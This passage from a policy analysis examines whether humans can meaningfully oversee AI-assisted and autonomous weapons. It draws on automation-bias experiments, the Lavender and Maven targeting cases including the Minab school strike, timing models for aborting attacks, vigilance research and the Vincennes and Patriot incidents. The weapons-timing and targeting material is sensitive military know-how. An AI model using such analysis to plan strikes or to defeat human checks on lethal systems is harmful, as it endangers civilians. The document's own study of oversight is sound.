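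Half of the advice was correct, so these rates measure deference, not error. Participants averaged only 53% on the practice pictures, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so the curve is better evidence of who defers to a machine than of who is wrong to defer.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To isolate real mistakes, they looked at the easier pictures, where a careful viewer could check the AI's advice.

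| Result on the easier pictures, with AI advice | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of all trials | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 4.4% to 12.1% | 15.0% to 21.3% |

The two papers disagree about whether the general public can stand in for the junior personnel who would do this task, which matters for policy. Horowitz and Kahn argued that it could, but the cadets in the later paper followed wrong advice less than half as often. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, whereas the comparable public hardly responded to this information. Background in AI, central to the earlier paper, made no significant difference in the later one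 once the analysis separated cadets from civilians. This doesn't refute the earlier curve, because the later analysis tested for a straight-line effect and could have missed a rise followed by a fall.

Military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, the two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% right in practice against 52% for the other group.

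Kahn and colleagues also report that people made the opposite error, rejecting correct advice (algorithm aversion), in about 45% of trials in both groups. This figure is probably too high. About half of the advice was correct, so a 45% rate would mean that people rejected roughly nine out of ten correct suggestions. The number of trials also matches the number of easier rounds with any AI advice, which suggests that the count includes people who had already given the right answer and kept it.

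Real operators would face at least two conditions that favour automation bias more than the experiment did. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator who receives a strike request sees the machine's label first. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people agree more readily with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. The advice in the experiment was also wrong half the time, and a weapon that unreliable would never enter service. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The cadets' 8% is therefore more likely to understate than overstate the problem in a real control room, although good training on a particular weapon could reduce it.

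Researchers disagree more broadly about whether experience with AI improves oversight. Kahn and colleagues see exposure to AI as part of the solution, while Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use weakens the skills and critical thinking that oversight requires. Both may be right, since a course on how classifiers fail could make an operator more sceptical, and a year of approving correct suggestions could undo the effect. A survey that takes a median of 12 minutes cannot detect that decline or the lapses of attention that come with long hours of monitoring.

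### Approval at speed in Gaza and Iran

Armies have already had people approve machine-generated targets at high speed. The systems involved are decision-support tools, which propose or organize targets, while people order and carry out the strikes. Their use provides evidence about the quality of human approval, but not about how well a weapon fires on its own.

The best-known case is Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on unnamed intelligence officers. One source, quoted by Longreads (2024), said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" checking that each target was a man. An officer quoted in Opinio Juris' *Lavender Unveiled* (2024) said that he checked dozens of targets a day this way and added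 no value as a human.

*Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) cites four sources who said the system had generated 37,000 potential targets. Fortune (2024) repeated the investigation's figure of 90% accuracy but noted that the sources were unnamed and their claims unverified. If both figures are right, about 3,700 people were wrongly on the list, and checking the target's sex would have removed only the women among them. An army willing to wait could have spent ten minutes on each name instead of 20 seconds. This would have taken about 6,200 hours, or three weeks for 30 analysts working ten-hour shifts.

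The Israel Defense Forces replied that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an assessment of the expected civilian harm for each one. Elliott points out that this reply does not explicitly deny the 20-second checks. He thinks the army described how the process is supposed to work, while the officers described how it worked in the first weeks of the war.

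Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, say that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. On that account, an analyst could follow the rules carefully and still approve the wrong person, because the rules allowed for such errors. Because anonymous testimony supports the 20-second figure and the army's description of its own rules counts against it, the figure is a serious allegation rather than an established average.

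The United States used AI-supported targeting on a larger scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Its Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and lets staff plan strikes in a single program. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said the system helped to identify top-priority targets and choose weapons. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Kahn and colleagues write that, before the war, an Army unit of 20 people using Maven had performed comparably to a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000 staff. A smaller staff also means that fewer people might notice a mistake.

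On that first day, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) attributes the strike to US forces and reports at least 157 deaths, including 120 schoolchildren. The building had once belonged to the military base next door. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found that a fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Defense One (2026). The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, says an analyst had noted changes at the site years before the strike, but no one acted on the note, and the military's information systems did not exchange data.

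How far AI contributed is still in dispute. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. In September, Bloomberg reported that an internal Pentagon review had attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to Erfan's newsletter *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), though the newsletter's headline blames only AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October.

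Whatever role Maven played, the people approving the strike seem to have lacked current information that could contradict the target file. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless someone compared new satellite photographs with old ones. More time with the same file would not have helped. Speed still matters because someone needs time to compare the photographs, and Defense One argues that Maven moves targets along faster than people can validate each step.

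Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, looked at Maven's early use, in Somalia, and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm, although supporters of these tools say they make strikes more accurate. The rise in the headline doesn't support the claim that AI makes strikes safer, but it also doesn't show that Maven caused the deaths, since many other things can change in a war at the same time.

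### Keeping approval from becoming routine

After Minab, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). Software may be good at spotting an old photograph or a missing note, but it will repeat the mistakes of the system it checks if both draw on the same records. Several remedies that rely on people have the same problem.

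A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. The young civilians in the experiment missed 18% of the machine's errors. Two reviewers with that miss rate would both miss only about 3% of the errors if their misses were independent, but close to 18% if they relied on the same outdated record.

Support for second review comes from practice. Replying to Elliott's article, a former military lawyer named Cox wrote that he had reviewed thousands of proposed targets and that his concerns had several times averted a strike that would have killed or injured civilians. He also wrote that lawyers cannot always review every target in a large war. Such review looks more feasible on Elliott's own figures than he suggests. Israel struck about 36 targets an hour in the first 100 hours, and he guesses that ten lawyers were on duty, which would give a lawyer nearly 17 minutes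 for each target. That may be enough time to review a known rocket-launching site but far too little for a family home.

A forced delay, which locks the approve button for a set period, is useless against an incoming missile. For slower attacks, it gives the operator time to think, but the operator may simply wait for the button to unlock. Mitchell and colleagues report that people do not easily switch from quick, habitual thinking to careful reasoning in the middle of a task. Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds raised the rate of deference to the AI by about 3.5 percentage points, but those rounds combined time pressure with hidden features, so the effect of time pressure alone is unclear. A delay is more promising if the operator has to use it for a specific task, such as obtaining a fresh image.

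Requiring operators to state their reasons has somewhat better support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. Writing a reason can encourage this, but operators can also paste the same phrase into every form. The evidence on anchoring suggests that it is better for the operator to look at the image and record a classification before seeing the machine's. This takes some time, but it also leaves a record of how often the operator and the machine disagree and which was right.

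Supervisors can seed test cases by mixing false proposals in with the real ones and counting how many the operator catches. Lyell and Coiera's finding about consistently accurate automation indirectly supports this, since operators who meet an error every week have a reason to keep looking. Seeding also measures how each operator performs on the actual task. But the system must make it impossible for an approved fake to release a weapon, and operators may learn to recognize fakes without getting better at catching real errors. Crude fakes, such as a bus labelled as a tank, would test only basic attention. A test modelled on Minab would use a proposal that matches every record on the screen, so that the operator could catch the mistake only by asking for a new photograph.

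## How much time does a supervisor need to stop an attack?

An operator who must approve each attack can take longer over a doubtful one, because the weapon will not fire without approval. A human-on-the-loop weapon attacks unless its supervisor intervenes, so a correct judgement that comes even one second too late does not stop the attack. The supervisor needs the same information and training as an approver and is just as prone to automation bias, but must also act before the weapon fires.

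### The timing condition

Whether a stop succeeds depends on two lengths of time. The abort window runs from the first visible sign that an attack is wrong to the last moment at which anyone can stop it. The intervention time is how long the person and the system together need to stop it. The supervisor has to notice that something is odd, understand what it means, decide to intervene and give a command. The command then has to reach the weapon, and the weapon's machinery has to obey it. Each step depends on the one before, so the times add up, and the stop works only if

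noticing + understanding + deciding + commanding + transmission + mechanical effect < abort window

Researchers who study drivers taking back control from automated cars use much the same condition. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) subtract the time a driver takes from the time the car allows and call the result the "takeover buffer". A negative buffer means the driver may not be ready when the automation disengages.

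The abort window opens when the error becomes visible, which may be long after it occurs. Cowen and Williams give the example of an unmanned boat that has to hold its position to launch weapons. If seaweed fouls the propeller, the automation adds engine power and the boat stays in place, so a supervisor who watches only its position sees nothing wrong until the engine can no longer hold it there. They want such automation to warn people when it is compensating for a problem, which would open the window earlier.

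Even a visible problem can take a long time to understand. Scharre recalls the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the automatic safety systems and the staff had reacted within 13 seconds. The staff then took eight minutes to discover that a cooling valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. A weapon's supervisor has an easier task in one respect, because they can stop an attack on a friendly aircraft without knowing why the computer made the mistake.

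Scharre also describes a crew stopping an attack just in time. In April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E was steering a weapon by its camera towards a suspected radar in Serbia. The picture became clear 12 seconds before impact and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer turned the weapon towards an empty field. The officer took nine seconds to react, despite already watching the right picture and steering the weapon by hand.

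### A worked example: the misidentified aircraft

Suppose a ship's air-defence system wrongly classes a friendly aircraft as hostile. The radar tracks the aircraft from 40 km away as it flies straight towards the ship, and the system will fire when the aircraft is 20 km away. At 250 m/s, roughly the speed of an airliner, the aircraft covers the 20 km between those two points in 80 seconds. At 700 m/s, about twice the speed of sound, it takes about 29 seconds.

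The table subtracts the time each intervention step takes from the time left before launch. The step times are assumptions, not measurements.

| Step | Assumed time | Left at 250 m/s | Left at 700 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error becomes visible at 40 km | – | 80 s | 29 s |
| Noticing that the track looks odd | 10 s | 70 s | 19 s |
| Understanding that the aircraft is friendly | 15 s | 55 s | 4 s |
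| Deciding to stop the attack | 5 s | 50 s | −1 s |
| Giving the command | 2 s | 48 s | −3 s |
| Transmission to the launcher | 1 s | 47 s | −4 s |
| Mechanical effect | 2 s | 45 s | −6 s |

The intervention takes 35 seconds in both cases. The supervisor saves the slow aircraft with 45 seconds to spare. With the fast aircraft, the supervisor understands the error about four seconds before launch and doesn't reach a decision in time.

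If the interceptor accepted a destruct command, the supervisor could still stop the attack after launch. An interceptor averaging 1,000 m/s would meet the fast aircraft about 12 seconds after launch, so the supervisor would have about five seconds to spare instead of being six seconds short.

So far the example assumes that the supervisor could see the error as soon as the radar picked up the aircraft. If the first sign of the error comes only at 30 km, when the pilot answers a radio call, the window shrinks to 40 seconds for the slow aircraft and 14 for the fast one. The supervisor can still save the slow aircraft, with five seconds to spare, but is about 21 seconds too late for the fast one. A radar that tracked both aircraft from 60 km would not help if the pilots still answered only at 30 km.

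The one-second transmission time also depends on a working cable. A ship's crew can usually rely on a cable, and can disconnect the weapon by hand if the software fails. A radio link to a distant weapon is slower and easier to disrupt, and jamming can block the command entirely.

Using a single figure for the intervention time, such as the average, can also hide failures. If nine stops in ten take 20 seconds and the tenth takes 90 because the supervisor was busy with another track, the average is 27 seconds. That is well within a 40-second window, but one stop in ten still fails. Cutting the nine quick stops to 15 seconds would lower the average but save no more aircraft. A navy therefore needs to know how often the intervention time exceeds the window.

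### Watching for an error that hardly ever comes

There is little research on how quickly weapons crews stop wrongful attacks, so ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a 2026 proposal for a minimum delay before lethal attacks, relies partly on studies of car drivers. Research on noticing rare events began with a military problem in the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers watched for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. The observers were trained and well motivated, but they missed more and more submarines as the watch went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a book chapter written with tank crews in mind.

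*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes the "Clock Test", which the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised for a study requested by the Royal Air Force. A pointer moved round a plain white surface in equal steps, one a second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and participants had to report each skip. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour, then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. A half-hour break restored it fully. Telling participants to be on high alert while an aircraft crossed an imaginary danger zone made no difference, so a commander probably can't solve the problem by ordering a crew to pay attention.

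Later experiments confirmed the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, shows results from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. Detections fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory, and from around 70% to just over 50% within two hours in the other two. Some experiments also found that people reacted more slowly to the signals they noticed. A long watch can therefore lengthen the intervention time and raise the chance that nobody intervenes.

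Psychologists still disagree about why vigilance declines over time. Observers may become less able to tell a signal from its background, may want stronger evidence before they report one, or may stop looking. According to *The vigilance decrement*, researchers have recently challenged the first explanation. The remedy depends on the cause. A supervisor who sees an odd track but waits for better evidence needs clear permission to stop the weapon on suspicion, while one who has stopped looking needs a break or an audible alarm.

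A wrongful attack is far rarer than the skips in Mackworth's test, and people detect rare signals less often and more slowly. But an air-defence crew in battle has more to watch than a blank dial, so the figures apply best to the quiet hours beforehand. Those hours still matter because they determine how alert the supervisor is when the first missile appears.

Short watches, regular breaks and practice with frequent errors should help. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who trained with many signals later did better even when signals were rare. This supports mixing false targets into exercises, which some propose for operators who approve attacks.

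### Losing track of the situation

A supervisor who notices an error must still understand it. In its account of the "out-of-the-loop" problem, the consultancy SA Technologies distinguishes detecting a failure from working out what state the system is in.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants carry out a navigation task with the help of an expert system (a program that applies stored knowledge to a decision), which then failed. Lower awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control participants had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that participants most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from actively working on the problem to passively following the program's work.

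This is awkward for human-on-the-loop control, which makes the person passive by design. One response is to give the supervisor part of the job. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined intermediate divisions of labour between person and computer as a way to keep operators involved. On a warship, the supervisor might classify doubtful tracks while the computer aimed and fired. This would keep the supervisor familiar with the traffic, but in a large attack it would also add work when the supervisor had the least time.

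Endsley and Kiris measured the delay in a navigation task, so nobody can convert it into seconds for a missile crew in combat. The same mechanism should still apply, because a supervisor who has only been watching must also work out what is happening before judging whether the weapon is wrong.

### How quickly drivers take back control

The largest body of measurements comes from automated cars, which sometimes need a human to take over within seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was the time from an alarm or a critical event on the road until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

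The studies yielded 520 average times, one for each group and condition. These averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79. At the fast end, drivers who only had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and little reason to hurry.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
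|---|---|
| Using a handheld device beforehand, rather than not | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, rather than staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Second takeover, rather than the first | −1.00 s |
| Audible alarm, rather than only a visual one | −1.41 s |
| Able to anticipate the request, rather than not | −0.54 s |

The figures for closed eyes, audible alarms and anticipation each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of practice matters particularly for weapons, because most of the 129 studies tested the same people repeatedly, while a real wrongful attack may be the first a supervisor has ever had to stop.

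Drivers also took longer to respond when they had more time, averaging 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. The times therefore partly reflect how fast people chose to act. A faster response is not always better, since some studies found that drivers in a hurry braked or steered dangerously hard. A hurried weapons supervisor may similarly overreact and stop a correct shot at an incoming missile.

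Zhang and colleagues warn that collision risk depends on the slowest responses, not the average. Conditions with longer average takeover times also had a wider spread (correlation 0.82), so whatever slows a typical driver tends to slow the slowest drivers even more. The averages also leave out drivers who never reacted, whose takeover time was effectively infinite.

Newer research has shifted from how long drivers need to take over to how much time a car should give them. Researchers often allow a distracted driver seven seconds. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers still have a poor grasp of the situation after that time, and recommendations in the studies they compare range from 5 to 15 seconds. They also note that takeover times on real roads can differ greatly from those in simulators, which produced almost all of Zhang's data. Four manufacturers reported a total of 1,143 takeovers,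 and their average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

A missile crew's task differs from a driver's in ways that mostly make it slower. A car usually sounds an alarm when the driver needs to take over, but nothing triggers an alarm when a weapon misreads a target. A driver who sees a crashed lorry knows at once what it means, whereas a supervisor must work out from symbols on a screen that a label is wrong. The driver's response time is also measured only up to the first deliberate movement of the wheel or pedal, while the time needed to stop an attack includes the time the weapon system takes to carry out the command.

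The crew has some advantages over the drivers in these experiments. Its members have trained for the job, several of them may be watching, and none should be reading a magazine, as some of the drivers were. The studies cannot confirm the 35 seconds assumed in the example, which could be too high for a good crew. But they also don't justify using the average of 2.72 seconds as the time needed to stop an attack.

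Pressing the button is probably the quickest part of stopping an attack. Liang and colleagues report that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet into position hardly varies between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. The United States made a related point at UN talks, saying that an operator who approves strikes by "reflexively pressing a button" exercises little or no judgment (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). The same is true of vetoes, because a supervisor who has time only for a reflex can stop the weapon but can't judge whether it needs stopping.

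### How much harm happens before the stop

A supervisor who is too late to stop the first wrongful attack may still prevent the next. Scharre thinks this is often the most that people can do, because they may learn of a failure only after it has happened. How much harm the supervisor prevents depends on how many times the weapon attacks before it stops, which is its firing rate multiplied by the stopping delay.

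If a weapon carries out six engagements a minute and its crew needs 40 seconds to stop it, four engagements take place before the stop. If each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the expected number of errors is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. If a shared fault, such as a corrupted code for recognizing friendly aircraft, makes every engagement wrong, there are four errors.

Testers cannot distinguish these two cases from the long-run error rate alone. Suppose the shared fault is present on one occasion in 20. The weapon then attacks four friendly aircraft on that occasion and none on the other 19, which also averages 0.2 errors per occasion. With independent errors, the chance of four wrong attacks in a row would be about one in 160,000.

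This is the core of Scharre's argument about operational risk. An army can install the same software in every weapon of a type, so a fault in one is likely to be a fault in all of them. If ten of the weapons in the example met the same conditions at once, they would carry out 40 wrongful attacks in 40 seconds. People make mistakes too, perhaps more often, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make exactly the same one. A shared mistake is more likely when they all work from the same outdated target file, although one of them may still stop to ask a question.

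The total damage also depends on how much the weapon carries and how far it can travel. Scharre compares several weapons that could use the same sensor to find enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that the crew firing it already knows of or suspects, whereas the Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. The Harpy has far more opportunity to find a wrong target, but each weapon can hit only one target. A reusable drone with the same sensor and several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. Loading fewer missiles would limit the damage without requiring anyone to react in time.

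When a person must approve each attack, a fault in one attack cannot lead to another without their approval. Scharre compares the approver to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. A supervisor can interrupt a series of faulty attacks only after the stopping delay, and a fast weapon may have fired most of its ammunition by then.

### How many weapons can one person supervise?

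How many weapons one supervisor can watch depends on the abort window, so no single limit suits every weapon. In the worked example, the steps after noticing an error take 25 seconds, so a 40-second window leaves 15 seconds for noticing it. Suppose the supervisor looks at each weapon's display for five seconds in turn and recognizes any error at once. In the worst case, an error appears just after the supervisor looks away, and finding it takes a full round of the displays. The supervisor can therefore watch three weapons with a 40-second window and 11 with an 80-second window, but cannot reliably watch even one with a 29-second window.

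These figures apply only when one weapon goes wrong at a time. Two are much more likely to go wrong together if they share a fault. The supervisor then has to understand and stop each of them, which takes another 25 seconds. A general cease-fire would avoid this delay, but it would also halt the weapons that were correctly defending the crew.

*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports mixed results from experiments in which people monitored several displays. When Jerison (1963) asked people to monitor three displays, their performance declined from the first signal instead of after several minutes. Adams and his colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, but participants missed signals throughout, so a steady detection rate does not prove that one person can manage the task.

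A military that limits how many drones one supervisor manages should base the limit on the busiest minute it expects, because a supervisor who can manage ten quiet drones may be unable to manage three under attack. Software that puts doubtful cases first could raise the limit, but it would help only with errors it flags as doubtful, since any it rates as high-confidence would go to the bottom of the list.

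### Enforced delays and slower fire

A government could require weapons to give supervisors more time to react. ARI proposes a delay of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would cover attacks on people and on platforms such as ships, aircraft and vehicles. It would exempt systems that shoot down incoming munitions, and commanders could waive it when operations required.

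ARI bases the lower limit on driver studies, which it interprets as showing that people need at least three seconds to gain even a minimal grasp of a situation and keep improving until about seven. For an upper limit, it cites research in which position reports delayed by ten seconds made it harder to tell friend from foe. This research seems a poor fit because it concerns old information, whereas a supervisor who watches a live picture for ten seconds gains information.

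Five seconds also looks low compared with the driving research, where it is the shortest period recommended by any study in Liang's comparison. The worked example assumes that noticing alone takes twice as long. ARI calls five seconds a floor and wants longer delays where there are many civilians or an attack is hard to reverse, but designers might treat the floor as enough. A waiver is also a problem because commanders are most likely to use it in the heat of an attack, when crews are most likely to confuse friend and foe.

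The military disadvantage of the delay depends on when the countdown starts. If the system recommends attacking an aircraft at 40 km and fires at 20 km, the five seconds pass while the aircraft is still approaching, and the delay creates no disadvantage. If an anti-ship missile first appears at 25 km and travels at 1,000 m/s, the crew has 25 seconds, and the delay uses a fifth of them. ARI acknowledges that a rival whose weapons fired at machine speed would gain an advantage.

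A large attack makes the delay less useful and riskier. If 12 aircraft approach together and a five-second countdown runs for each at the same time, the supervisor has less than half a second per aircraft on average. Running the countdowns one after another would give the supervisor five seconds for each aircraft but delay the last shot by a minute.

The crew can also give the supervisor more time by letting the target come closer before firing. If the ship in the worked example held its fire until 15 km, the supervisor would gain 20 seconds with the slow aircraft and seven with the fast one, which is just enough to make up the shortfall. But if the aircraft was hostile, the ship would have less time for a second shot after a miss, and the enemy might already have fired.

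Slowing a weapon's rate of fire reduces the harm it can do before a supervisor stops it, but doesn't give the supervisor more time to intervene. With a 40-second stopping delay, cutting the rate from six engagements a minute to three reduces the number of wrongful attacks from four to two. Against 12 incoming missiles, though, the slower rate would lengthen the defence from two minutes to four, and most of the missiles would arrive before the defence was complete. A weapon that searches for parked vehicles could fire at long intervals with little loss of effectiveness, because its targets will often still be there a few minutes later.

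Even very fast defences can include a human step if other safeguards handle most of the checks. ARI exempts C-RAM, the land-based version of Phalanx, because it has only seconds to fire. Yet Scharre reported in 2016 that a person still authorized each C-RAM engagement. The system automatically marked no-fire zones around friendly aircraft, and the operator made a last check that the target was a rocket or mortar shell and that the airspace was clear. This narrow check takes much less time than judging an unfamiliar situation. But if an aircraft were missing from the system's data, the system would not mark a no-fire zone around it, and the operator would have to spot it unaided.

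A compromise between free fire and individual approval is to let the weapon fire a few shots and then pause until someone tells it to continue. Stock exchanges adopted similar pauses, called circuit breakers, after a crash in May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a fall of almost 10% in the Dow Jones index within minutes. On one day in August 2015, they tripped more than 1,000 times. An exchange can halt trading for everyone, but a ship's pause doesn't stop the enemy's missiles. With a pause after every four shots, a crew facing 12 missiles would have to authorize more fire twice. If each decision took five seconds, missiles travelling at 1,000 m/s would come ten kilometres closer during the pauses. However, the pauses would mean that a shared fault could cause at most four wrongful attacks before a person had to agree to more.

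## What happened when people supervised automated air defences in combat?

Air-defence crews in combat, unlike drivers in a simulator, know that people may die if they react too slowly. They have had to judge tracks on a screen while under attack, with faulty equipment and several other jobs to do. Military investigators have reconstructed a few of their mistakes, sometimes to the second. The investigators' reports record what the crews could see, how long they had, and why nobody stopped the shot.

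### USS Stark and USS Vincennes

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The ship's defences did not fire, and 37 sailors died.

The US military then revised its rules of engagement, the orders on when its forces may fire. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the new rules stressed that commanders did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Less than 14 months later, an American cruiser in the same region shot down an airliner.

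On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The ship's Aegis radar detected the airliner 87 km away. About seven minutes later, Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key, and two missiles killed all 290 people on board. Aegis tracked the aircraft, but people decided what it was and whether to attack, so this was human-in-the-loop control.

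The ship's data tapes show that the airliner climbed steadily, stayed inside its air corridor and sent the kind of identification code that civilian aircraft use. But the crew came to believe it was an F-14 fighter diving at them.

The F-14 label came from a single reply to an electronic query, in a code the crew associated with Iranian fighters. The airliner was not sending that code. The operator had aimed the query at the area around the airfield, and the equipment did not follow a moving aircraft unless someone adjusted it by hand, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The flight had left 27 minutes late, so it did not match the airline timetable. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the room disputed the label.

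Rogers told his headquarters that he would fire when the aircraft came within 37 km. When it did, he waited, because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. When it was between 28 and 22 km away, an operator began reporting that it was descending. Twenty to 30 seconds after the first report, Rogers decided to fire. The missiles launched 17 seconds after he turned the key and took another 21 seconds to reach the airliner, which was at 13,500 feet and still climbing.

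Nobody has fully explained the false reports. Medical experts who advised the investigators suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress rejects information that does not fit what they expect. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software's role in military accidents, puts more weight on the displays. Aegis showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings in their heads during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer with combat experience, had argued for such an indicator while the contractor RCA was developing the system in the 1970s. The computer may also have changed the airliner's track number without alerting anyone and given the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. An operator who looked up the old number would have seen the Navy aircraft's descent.

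General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought Rogers had less than a minute to decide, because the gunboats had held his attention until then. But the correct altitude had been on the consoles for minutes. The officer advising Rogers passed on the false reports without looking at the console in front of him, although the man making them was by then shouting. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. The crew could not resolve every doubt about the aircraft, but it had time to check the console, which would have taken seconds. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that a senior officer confirm important reports, particularly ones that change just as the captain is about to fire.

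The two reviewers disagreed about whether a correct altitude report would have saved the flight. Crist wrote that the last false report may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have decided the outcome, because the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had ignored warnings, and a climbing aircraft could still attack. Crowe had earlier repeated the crew's version in public, saying that the airliner was diving and outside its usual corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares that account with the investigators' findings.

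Aegis would not necessarily have done better alone, even though its data were right. Crowe pointed out that Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type. Local orders also told crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". An automatic mode whose rules repeated those orders would have started by giving these aircraft the same label.

### Patriot in 2003

The crew of the Vincennes misreported data that the ship's system had measured correctly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft after the system misclassified them and its operators accepted the classifications.

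Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, which is human-in-the-loop, and an automatic mode, which is human-on-the-loop. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He argues that Safeguard's logic suited nuclear war, where missing a warhead would be catastrophic, but does not suit Patriot, which operates at lower altitudes crowded with aircraft that are easy to misidentify. He warned Army developers and trainers about the automatic mode in 1992, but the warning had no effect.

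The first victims were the two crew members of a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The computer's target profile was based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world and was so broad that an aircraft starting its descent to land fitted it. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the aircraft's identification equipment, received no answer and fired in self-defence.

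Hawley considers reliance on the automatic mode a cause of both shootings, but the British board says the crew decided to launch. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had practised recognizing threats rather than false alarms.

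They also had almost nothing to check the label against. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning the pilot. The battery lacked the codes for a simpler identification check that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through another battery and could not see the wider air picture.

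Waiting would have been risky for the crew, because a real anti-radiation missile might have killed them. The board's preferred correction, which did not rely on the crew taking that risk, was a much narrower target profile based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

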